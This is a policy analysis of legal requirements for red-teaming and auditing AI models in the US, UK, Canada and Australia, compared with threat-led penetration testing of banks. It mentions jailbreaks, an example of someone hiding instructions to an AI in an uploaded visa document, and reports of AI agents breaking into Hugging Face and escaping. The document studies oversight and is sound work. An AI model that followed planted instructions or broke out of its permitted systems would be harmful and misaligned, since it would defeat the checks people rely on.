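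Only licensed "independent verification organizations" could carry out the adequacy assessments. To get a license, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods. Once licensed, it would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the report. The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It could read the full report and supporting materials, whereas officials in Illinois have a clear right only to a redacted copy.

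The developer would still choose its verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That seems right about speed, but a developer may well prefer a fast, competent verifier that asks few awkward questions, and licensing would have to counteract this preference. The bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's license if a model it verified fails to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier would therefore have good reason to record its doubts. It would have less to fear from victims of a catastrophe, because the bill makes it immune from lawsuits except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

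### Against what standard

Verifiers would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Read literally, this is a lenient standard for valuable models. Suppose a verifier puts a model's benefits at $100 billion and the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The two sides balance when the probability of the catastrophe is

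100 billion / 1 trillion = 10%.

A model with an 8% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would pass. Its red team would only need to rule out probabilities above 10%, which takes far less work than ruling out those above 1 in 10,000. The bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments. A sensible official would use that power to demand more, but the developer could argue that this exceeded the statutory definition.

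King, who supports the bill, identifies two gaps in its coverage. The first is that a developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a research company that had not started selling anything could spend well over $10 billion without triggering an adequacy assessment. The second is that the department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve. King would count a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold, and would let the department raise or lower the compute threshold.

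*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the many duties that the bill assigns to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, including writing the rules, licensing the verifiers and reviewing every incident report. The bill mentions the official's appointment in a definition and authorises no specific budget. The requirement for adequacy assessments would begin a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the office were slow to license one, going without an assessment would remain legal for longer.

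The penalties are much higher than those in the states. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued, so a developer that went 100 days without a required audit could owe up to $100 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and ignoring the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act soon, the first compliance audits would not be due for another year.

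### Whether it would override state law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, or incident reports. The disclosures expressly include the methods and results of red teaming. The bill doesn't mention red teaming anywhere else, so it limits what states may require on the subject but adds no requirements of its own.

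It is unclear whether existing state laws would survive. King describes the clause as covering new state laws, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as "aimed at" statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill doesn't define "new" or give a cut-off date. A state could argue that a duty already in force isn't new. A developer could reply that a ban on enforcing state laws would make little sense if it covered only laws that the bill already stopped states from adopting. I think the developer would have the better argument if courts gave weight to the sponsors' summary, but Congress could settle the question by adding a date.

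Losing the state laws would weaken the rules against false statements, even though the federal audit is stronger. California forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any setting. The federal bill would punish false statements only in documents that it requires. A developer could not knowingly mislead readers in a transparency report, and a very large developer could not misrepresent or omit anything material in the report it files after an assessment. A blog post describing two days of work as "extensive red teaming" would fall outside these rules. However, states could still apply general consumer protection laws, so the bill would probably not affect California's case against OpenAI.

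An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so until Congress acts, the administration has to challenge state laws in other ways. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

### How the defence works in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few uses of AI. For private companies, the main ones are intentionally encouraging self-harm, violence or crime; intentionally and unlawfully discriminating against a protected group; and producing certain illegal sexual material. The act doesn't require red teaming, but a company can't be found liable for a violation it discovers through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

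Suppose a company sells software that scores people who apply to rent flats. A contractor who dislikes immigrants has secretly instructed the software to mark down people with Spanish surnames. The company's red team submits 500 pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname, and the Spanish name gets the lower score in 410 of them. The company finds the hidden instruction, removes it and changes who may edit the software. Two months later, a rejected applicant complains to the state's attorney general.

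1. The attorney general must send the company a notice and allow 60 days before suing. The company answers that it has cured the violation, encloses proof and describes its new controls. If that is enough, the case ends there without any need for the red-teaming defence.
2. The attorney general may argue that the violation can't be cured, because people have already lost homes. The penalty for an incurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000.
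3. In court, the company relies on the red-teaming defence. It produces the 500 pairs, the scores and the dates, which show that its testers found the problem before anyone complained.

The Texas act punishes intentional discrimination, which is why the example includes the contractor. If the software had learned the same bias by accident from old rental decisions, the company would probably not have violated the act, and it wouldn't need the defence. Red teams usually find accidental flaws, so the Texas defence is likely to matter less often than its wording suggests.

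The provision also doesn't require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it protects a company that discovers the instruction and leaves it in place. A court would probably resist that reading, since a company that keeps using software it knows to be discriminatory may be committing a new and plainly intentional violation.

### Colorado's stricter conditions

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act also covered accidental discrimination, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent it in decisions such as hiring and housing. The legislature later postponed the start date from February to June 2026 and then amended the act. The 2024 text shows how to write a stricter defence, but it may no longer reflect what a company can plead today.

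The original defence was harder to establish than the IAPP's summary suggests. According to that summary, a company could comply by showing that it had done adversarial testing or red teaming.

| | Texas | Colorado, 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the violation through red teaming | Sufficient under the defence's wording | Necessary if the company relies on red teaming, but not sufficient |
| Fix the violation | Not required by the defence | Required |
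| Follow a recognised risk management framework | Required only if an internal review found the violation | Required |
| Minimum hours, skill or coverage of testing | None | None |

Under the 2024 text, the rental company would have had to prove that it had removed the instruction and that it otherwise followed NIST's AI risk framework or a comparable one. Colorado also defined "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" as NIST uses the terms. That might have excluded casual chatbot use, but it didn't set a minimum amount of testing.

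### What the defence rewards

Neither version sets a minimum quality of testing, but under both, the defence works only if the test finds the violation. A token exercise that finds nothing gives the company no protection under this defence. The duty to test in Article 55 of the EU AI Act lacks this check. Under the defence, engineers and lawyers also have a reason to want the red team to succeed, because a written record of a flaw becomes evidence in the company's favour.

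The check is crude, though. A company that tried only ten pairs of surnames and found the bias by luck could use the defence as easily as one that tried 10,000. It could then stop without testing for bias against disabled applicants, and would lose protection only if somebody else found that bias first. The Texas provision also sets no deadline for discovering a problem. A company could receive a complaint about surnames, run a quick test the next day and claim to have discovered the problem through red teaming. The attorney general can demand information about the software's known limitations and how the company measures the software's performance. If the company kept dated records, this information should help to establish the order of events.

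A company that tested for months but missed the flaw cannot use either defence. Under Colorado's 2024 text, its records might help show that it took reasonable care, but a court would have to judge the quality of the testing for itself.

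## What the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia require

No law in the United Kingdom requires AI developers to red-team their models. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Canada's general AI bill lapsed in January 2025. In December 2025, Australia dropped a plan to make testing compulsory for high-risk and general-purpose AI.

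Canada and Australia have narrower binding rules, separate from the attack tests that financial regulators run for banks. Canada requires federal departments to test the systems they use to make decisions about people, and an Australian online safety standard requires some generative AI services to test for a few kinds of illegal or harmful material. The UK relies on a government institute that tests models with the developers' permission.

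### Testing by agreement in the UK

The UK set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Its staff test advanced models themselves and do not supervise the tests that developers run, so it is an evaluator rather than an auditor. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it covers only developers that agree to take part.

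The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test publicly available models without an agreement with the developer. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes April 2024 tests of public models covering hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Anyone with an account can try to break a public model in much the same way. AISI needs the developer's consent to see a model before release, to use a version with fewer safeguards, or to learn how the filters work. No statute sets out what access it should get, so each developer decides how much to offer.

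Early access is the most valuable of these because the developer can fix a flaw before the public finds it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, describes the work in similar terms in the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

That announcement introduced AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, and that protection varied between companies. But AISI's red team needed hours, up from minutes, to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules.

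Figures like these would help a regulator recognise token testing. If a skilled government team needs several hours to break a model, a developer can't infer much from a one-hour test that found nothing. The figures also suggest that AISI's own red teaming is more than token, since it broke every system it tested. However, the public can't learn from a report on trends how thoroughly a particular developer tested a particular model, and AISI has no duty to publish an assessment of that.

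The arrangement was disrupted in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

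A delay of 17 days would use up more than half of a 30-day testing period. A foreign government caused this delay, so an agreement between AISI and a developer couldn't have prevented it. A British statute might not have prevented it either. The Commons committee notes that companies based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a US company faced with conflicting British and US demands would probably obey the US government, which had already used export controls against two Anthropic models in June.

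### The missing frontier AI bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had proposed a statutory code requiring companies to share information about their testing, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

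In office, the government at first repeated the promise. It agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would soon consult on binding rules, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. This would have made the institute harder to abolish but, as SCL describes the plan, would not necessarily have given it a right to see any model.

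The government's legislative programme of 13 May 2026 included no such bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). It did include a bill on regulatory "sandboxes", which would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test innovative products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A company in a sandbox tests whether its product works under lighter regulation but doesn't have to attack the product, so a sandbox is not a substitute for a duty to red-team.

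A minister was asked that month whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. The minister replied that many rules already apply to AI at the point of use, and that ministers had taken new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Rules at the point of use can give a hospital or an employer a reason to test the AI product it buys. They work less well for flaws in the underlying model, because the hospital usually can't examine the model's internals or attack a version without safeguards.

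OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether the voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before deployment.

Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to a current cyber security bill and consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. It also promised support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Incident reports could reveal poor testing after something had gone wrong, but they do not replace examining the tests before release.

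The Commons committee's November report listed ten gaps in British policy, including no statutory powers for access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to halt a deployment. The report recommends that the government close these gaps, but its recommendations do not bind developers.

### Whether voluntary access produces better tests

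One argument for the present system is that developers tell a trusted partner more than they would tell a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body.

Suppose AISI's testers are struggling with a new filter. An engineer at a cooperative company might tell them which kinds of request worry the company most, fix a software bug that is slowing them down, and give them a version of the model without the filter. If the testers could fine the company, its lawyers might insist on written questions and hand over only what the law required.

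Voluntary access can also begin earlier. AISI already tests models before release, which the European Commission may have no power to do.

A developer can refuse, delay or limit voluntary access. The Commons committee says cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. If AISI finds a serious jailbreak the day before a launch, the company may decide the flaw is tolerable and launch anyway.

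Refusals are a particular problem because they are unlikely to be random. A developer that ran only token tests has more reason to refuse AISI access than one that tested carefully. A developer that wants to avoid the embarrassment of refusing could instead offer two days of access through a text box. AISI could decline the offer or describe the limits when it publishes its results, but it can't insist on better access.

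Dependence on goodwill might also affect what the testers report, since an institute that needs a company's permission to examine its next model has some reason to soften its criticism of the last one. The finding that every system could be bypassed suggests that AISI is willing to publish unwelcome results, but criticising the whole industry is easier than naming one company that withheld the access AISI's testers needed.

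These arguments are partly compatible. The Tony Blair Institute objects to giving AISI the powers of a regulator, but it also discusses a narrow bill on frontier AI safety that would leave details such as model access to competent authorities. Parliament could give another body the power to demand access when a developer refuses, and keep AISI as the technical partner. Companies might become more guarded if they suspected AISI would pass its findings to that body, so the law would have to specify what the two could share.

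On balance, there is a stronger case for such a reserve power than for relying on goodwill alone. It would leave cooperative arrangements largely unchanged and matter mainly for developers that do not cooperate. The European experience supports this, since the information OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their agents' escapes did not satisfy the AI Office.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that AISI should depend less on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators, with the national accreditation body certifying firms that meet its requirements. Other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Certified firms would add testers with known skills, and developers would find it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator was available. But a developer could still refuse to work with a certified firm.

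### Why the criminal law got in the way of testing

British law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including images generated by AI. The law made no exception for developers testing whether their own models could produce them. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, companies were "legally blocked" from this testing or faced significant legal risk.

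The difficulty arises when a test succeeds. Suppose a developer adds a filter to an image model and asks a red team to get around it.

1. A tester finds wording that defeats the filter, and the model produces an illegal image. The tester may now have committed an offence by making it.
2. The tester saves the image as evidence, as good red-teaming practice would normally require, and may be committing a possession offence.
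3. The tester sends it to the engineer who has to repair the filter, which may count as distribution.

Lord Hanson, the minister who presented the change to the House of Lords, said that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during testing (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)). A weak test that never got past the filter would have carried much less legal risk, so the law discouraged thorough testing in particular. According to the government's memorandum, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked.

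Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. These offences cover child abuse material, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent, and include the equivalent offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The bill originally allowed testing only of tools built to generate child abuse images. The final wording also covers testing whether a technology "may be used" to create prohibited material. The addition matters more to AI developers, because a general image model may be able to produce such material even though it was not built to.

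The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 was one of them, but a red team faces the same legal risk as before until both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has then authorised the team.

The government has said it could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025)). According to the memorandum, it could also authorise staff in government departments. An expert group was to help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of the people doing the work.

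The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This part did not take effect in June. An official factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Once the offence is in force, authorisation will be more important for researchers who want to examine such a tool, since they could otherwise commit an offence by possessing a copy.

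Section 111 permits testing but does not require it. A developer that never applies for authorisation does not breach the section, even if its model is easy to misuse. Campaigners wanted the government to require developers to use the new arrangement, according to coverage of the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

They had a point, because authorisation may be a burden. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and breaking a condition can become a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Responsible developers would take on this work and expense, which careless ones could avoid by not testing. The government would monitor whether authorised testers follow their conditions, but a tester could handle every image securely and still try only ten simple prompts. The Act itself doesn't require better testing or a report of the results, though the Secretary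 of State could use the conditions to demand either.

The EU's July 2026 amendments leave such a defence to national law. The British scheme suggests how much a legislator has to decide before testers can rely on one.

### Canada's voluntary code

Canada had no general AI law when it asked developers to red-team their systems. The government's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management of Advanced Generative AI Systems* (2023) commits developers that sign it to test their systems in a wide variety of ways before deployment and to use adversarial testing, which it equates with red teaming, to identify vulnerabilities.

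Under the code, a developer may use its own staff for red teaming, but if a system will be available to the public, the code also calls for third-party audits before release. The developer should publish information about the system's capabilities and limitations. It does not have to give a regulator its test records, and no public body checks whether the red teaming took place or how good it was. The code sets no minimum amount of testing, so the earlier example of six contractors working for two days would arguably satisfy the wording on red teaming.

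The first signatories, in September 2023, included the Canadian language model developer Cohere, the telecommunications company TELUS and BlackBerry, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many companies that joined later mainly sell or use AI products and do not train the most capable models. Their promise to red-team is still useful, because the tools and instructions a company adds to somebody else's model can introduce flaws. But it gives the public no information about how the original developer tested that model.

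The government intended the code as a bridge to a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased results. It left most of the detail to later regulations and did not itself set out a red-teaming programme. Unlike the voluntary code, however, it would have let a minister order an audit, by an independent auditor if necessary, where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

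The bill died on 6 January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, signalled that he would not simply bring it back, and the government introduced no general replacement in 2025. The code therefore remained in place without the law that was supposed to succeed it. A signatory that abandons the code faces no penalty under it, but risks criticism and could face a claim for misleading customers if it keeps advertising its membership.

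### Canada's rules for its own systems

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, adopted in 2019, binds federal departments but not AI companies. It covers automated systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, such as those that sort visa applications.

A department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Before launch, it must test for unintended bias and other factors that could unfairly affect the results, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. From the second level upwards, it must also arrange a peer review. The reviewers may come from a university, another public body, a non-governmental organisation or a specialised firm, and a system at the highest level needs more than one reviewer. The department publishes the full review or a plain-language summary.

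For the visa system, testers might submit paired applications that differ only in nationality, as in the Texas rental example. This could uncover serious discrimination, but it might not reveal that an applicant can win approval by hiding an instruction to the AI in an uploaded document, which a red team would try. A peer reviewer could ask about such attacks, but could also complete the review from documents, without using the system.

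The directive still has two features that the voluntary code lacks. First, reviews are normally published, so outsiders can see who reviewed a system and what they examined. Second, when a department buys proprietary software, it must secure the government's right to access and test the system if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The contract thus lets Canada test a system without the company's consent at the time, a right that AISI lacks in the UK. This right covers only systems that the government buys.

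Canada also opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It mainly funds and carries out research. Britain's AISI had announced a partnership with it earlier that year, according to AISI's progress report. The Canadian institute was not set up as a regulator, so, like AISI, it needs developers' agreement to get access to unreleased models.

### Australia's abandoned guardrails

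In September 2024 the Australian government published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. The fourth of its ten guardrails would have required organisations to test the performance of AI models and systems and to monitor them after deployment. The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to general-purpose models.

The tenth guardrail would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had complied with the other guardrails. The final rules could have assigned this check to the developer, a third party or a public body, although a developer assessing itself would have provided little extra assurance.

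In its *National AI Plan* of December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws instead. It argued that Australia already had largely technology-neutral rules on matters such as consumer protection, privacy and discrimination, and could adapt them where necessary. These laws can punish a company whose product harms or misleads people. They generally give the company an indirect reason to test, because a court may ask what precautions it took, but they don't require it to look for flaws in advance.

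Voluntary guidance partly overlaps with the abandoned guardrails. The *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the National AI Centre published in October 2025 for organisations that use or develop AI, includes "test and monitor" among six essential practices. A small business can follow that practice by checking a chatbot against typical customer questions before launch, and it does not have to send the results to anyone.

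The government also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with about A$30 million in funding, to monitor, test and share information on new AI capabilities and risks. It was due to start work in early 2026. The announcement gave it an advisory role supporting the regulators that already enforce Australian law, but no power of its own to order a developer to hand over a model.

### The Australian duty to test for illegal material

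Australia's clearest binding rule on testing is in an industry standard under its online safety law. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024 and covers "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many websites and apps. It mainly targets child sexual exploitation material, pro-terrorist material, and depictions of extreme crime and violence. It has a separate category for "high impact" generative AI services, broadly those that people could use to produce the most harmful kinds of material.

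Providers of these services must regularly review and test their models for the risk that users will generate such material. They must then promptly adjust the models and add safeguards to reduce that risk. Article 55 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers both to look for risks and to act on what they find. The standard does not prescribe red teaming by name, but a provider that tested only with non-adversarial prompts would learn little about misuse.

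The standard has no training compute threshold, so it can cover a small image generator far below the EU's threshold. This suits the harm in question, because people can make abusive images with fairly small models. But a provider could comply fully without checking whether its model can help someone attack a power station.

The provider may do the testing itself, and does not have to publish the results or automatically send each test to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The Commissioner can require a provider to report on how it has complied, and can seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches. These powers give the Commissioner leverage over testing, but the Commissioner has to know which provider to ask.

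The regulator has used the standard against "nudify" services, which turn photographs of people into fake naked images of them. In September 2025, it warned a British company behind several of these services, and the company withdrew them from Australia. The case was relatively easy because the services' purpose made the danger obvious and the regulator did not have to decide how many attacks a good red team should have tried.

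A general-purpose image model would be a harder case. Its provider could produce records of regular tests in which the filter blocked every prompt, and the Commissioner would have to judge whether those prompts resembled what a determined offender would type. The provider would also face a version of the British problem, since it must look for illegal output without illegally producing it. It can reduce that legal risk by testing whether the filter rejects a request before the model generates anything, but such a test does not show what the model would produce if somebody found wording that the filter missed.

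## Mandatory attack tests in finance

EU financial regulators take part in a bank's attack test, so they don't have to judge it from its records alone. In a method called threat-led penetration testing, hired testers attack a bank's working systems without warning the staff who defend them. They imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target that bank. The method is much older than the AI rules and applies whether or not the bank uses AI.

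The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology risk in finance, has required selected firms to run these tests since January 2025. Its Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the supervisor can change the frequency. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

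### One European test from start to finish

The rules cover systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge, which may be a national regulator or the European Central Bank, can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test and can add firms outside these categories.

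1. Scope. The authority notifies the bank, which has six months to submit a list of all its critical or important functions, such as payments. The bank must explain why it has included or excluded each one. Its board approves the document, and then the authority does. A small "control team" of bank staff runs the test and keeps it secret from almost everyone else there.
2. Testers. Article 27, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*, demands testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". An external team needs a manager with five years' relevant experience and at least two testers with two years each. The authority checks the evidence and can stop the bank from hiring them.
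3. Threat intelligence. A separate outside team typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find, such as leaked staff passwords. The bank then selects at least three scenarios. Between them, these must cover disrupted services, corrupted data and stolen information. The authority approves the intelligence report and the attack plan based on it.
4. Attack. The testers have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed goals, known as "flags", on live systems. One flag might be the ability to send a fraudulent payment. They report to the authority every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up". For example, if no employee opens their malicious attachment, the bank might open it for them so that they can test the defences behind it.
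5. Replay. The testers write a report that includes the attacks that failed. The defenders, who now learn about the test, write their own report and match each attack step they detected to entries in their logs. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams go through it again together and explore weaknesses that the testers had no chance to examine.
6. Repair. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix and who is responsible for it.

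The authority then issues an attestation, which records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents officials examined. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure.

The process takes about 14 months if the bank uses all the time allowed for scoping, replay and the repair plan, and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks. This total excludes the authority's approval time. FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, describes the tests as "very resource-intensive".

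Some firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but they must use only outsiders for every third test. DORA requires the significant banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly to use outsiders every time.

Attacking live systems can cause damage, so the control team must assess the risks beforehand and can suspend the test. The testers must have "kill switches" tied to the agreed scope and dates, and must remove any malware or backdoors they leave behind.

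### The UK, Canada and Australia

The UK developed this approach with CBEST, which its financial regulators have used since 2014. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, later created Intelligence-led Cyber Resilience Testing (I-CRT), and Australia created the programme described in the Council of Financial Regulators' *Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises (CORIE) Framework* (2022).

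| | Who takes part | Is it mandatory? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DORA | Systemically important banks and other major firms | Yes, by law | Weekly updates, both teams' reports and the repair plan |
| UK, CBEST | Important firms that regulators select, and some volunteers | Regulators request it under a guide | All the main documents, normally unredacted |
| Canada, I-CRT | Systemically important banks and internationally active insurers | Recommended every three years | A separate report without sensitive technical details |
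| Australia, CORIE | Firms chosen according to risk | By invitation | Intelligence and attack reports, and the repair plan |

The non-EU programmes are less voluntary than the table suggests. OSFI's framework says it does not set regulatory expectations, and ITBusiness.ca's *Canada’s big banks, insurers to face tougher cyber tests* calls it a recommendation. But OSFI selects the bank, sends it a formal letter and follows up on the findings through ordinary supervision. A bank that refused would still need a good relationship with OSFI on other matters. An AI developer risks much less by refusing to cooperate with Britain's AI Security Institute, because the institute doesn't supervise it.

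The Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, calls CBEST "regulator-led" and requires firms to use accredited testers. The draft cyber security guidance that UK regulators published in November 2026 only clarifies existing rules, according to Shepherd's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026).

Australia's programme tests firms more extensively if their failure could do more damage. The riskiest firms face three scenarios, and their intelligence and attack stages together take five to nine months. The regulators' coordinators supply one of the scenarios, so they can compare how different firms cope with a similar attack. They also compare reports, and if one testing company rates a weakness as low risk and another rates it as high, they contact the company and the bank concerned. However, the coordinators destroy the participants' data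 at the end of each cycle, which protects the banks but makes it harder to compare tests from different years.

### What the tests uncover

Testers in 13 British assessments recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). The Bank doesn't report how many attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

Many of the weaknesses testers found were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little to check callers' identities. Some firms had tuned their monitoring so badly that they were less able to spot attacks early.

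The same firms had rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded the targets in every area. These scores don't contradict the test results, because gathering and using threat intelligence is a different skill from keeping attackers out. But a regulator that had seen only the self-assessments would have had a much more favorable view of the firms.

The problems also persist. The 2024 report had already found "continued gaps" in firms' basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024). The repeated findings suggest that publishing general lessons has not been enough to get other firms to fix the same weaknesses. They don't show that firms ignore their own results, because the regulators can choose different firms each year. In the eurozone, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*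 (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank's latest annual review, which drew on general supervision rather than attack tests, found deficiencies in cyber security and technology at 92% of lenders.

### Why a token exercise is hard to pass off

The two-day exercise with six contractors and a text box would not be approved under the European rules. The authority could reject its scope, scenarios or contractors. Three testers working full-time for 12 weeks would work a total of 180 days, compared with 12 for the six contractors.

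The bank also can't end the attack phase on its own, because the testers, the control team, the intelligence provider and the authority's test managers must all agree. AI developers decide alone when to stop testing. Leg-ups (help given to testers who get stuck) make the test more thorough, because a team that fails to break in from outside must still test the systems inside.

Officials who suspect that the testers exaggerated their work can also check the defenders' logs. If the testers claim to have spent a week trying to enter the payment system, officials may be able to tell from the logs whether anything happened there. A quiet attack may leave no trace, but the testers can demonstrate it during the replay.

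The European Commission also encourages authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank during the test. This makes it easier for the bank to treat the manager as a partner, although the bank's supervisors later see the main findings. Giving the two jobs to different people, sometimes within the same authority, eases the tension that the Tony Blair Institute saw between testing and regulating.

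Some weak testing can still escape the authority:

- The rules set a minimum number of weeks but no minimum hours. Testers could spread a modest amount of work over 12 weeks, and the weekly reports would reveal this only to an official who knew what good progress looked like.
- The bank chooses and pays the testers, who may hope to be hired again. British regulators strongly encourage firms to change providers and question those that don't. The European standards don't require a bank to switch from one outside company to another.
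- Someone on the control team could warn the defenders. The bank would then appear better at detecting attacks than it really is, and officials might have no way to tell.
- In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet all the requirements if it takes measures to reduce the resulting risks. The attestation was apparently meant to disclose this, but the published regulation refers to a paragraph that doesn't exist.
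- Officials may not get enough technical detail to repeat an attack. OSFI's version of the report leaves out system names and configurations, and European authorities can ask for reports without sensitive information. This limits the damage if the authority itself is hacked, but it also limits what its experts can check.

The authority also can't tell when a test left out an attack that nobody thought of. Its test managers can suggest attacks, but only ones they think of themselves. Planting a flaw or hiring a second team would show more directly what the testers miss, but the European standards require neither.

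### What would work for AI models

Most of this supervision could also be applied to AI testing. The AI Office could approve a developer's scenarios and testers, receive weekly reports and have a say in when testing stops. If outside specialists described the attacker, as they do for banks, a developer could no longer limit the test by assuming the attacker is a lone amateur. If the testers can't get past a filter, the developer can give them the equivalent of a leg-up, a version of the model without the filter.

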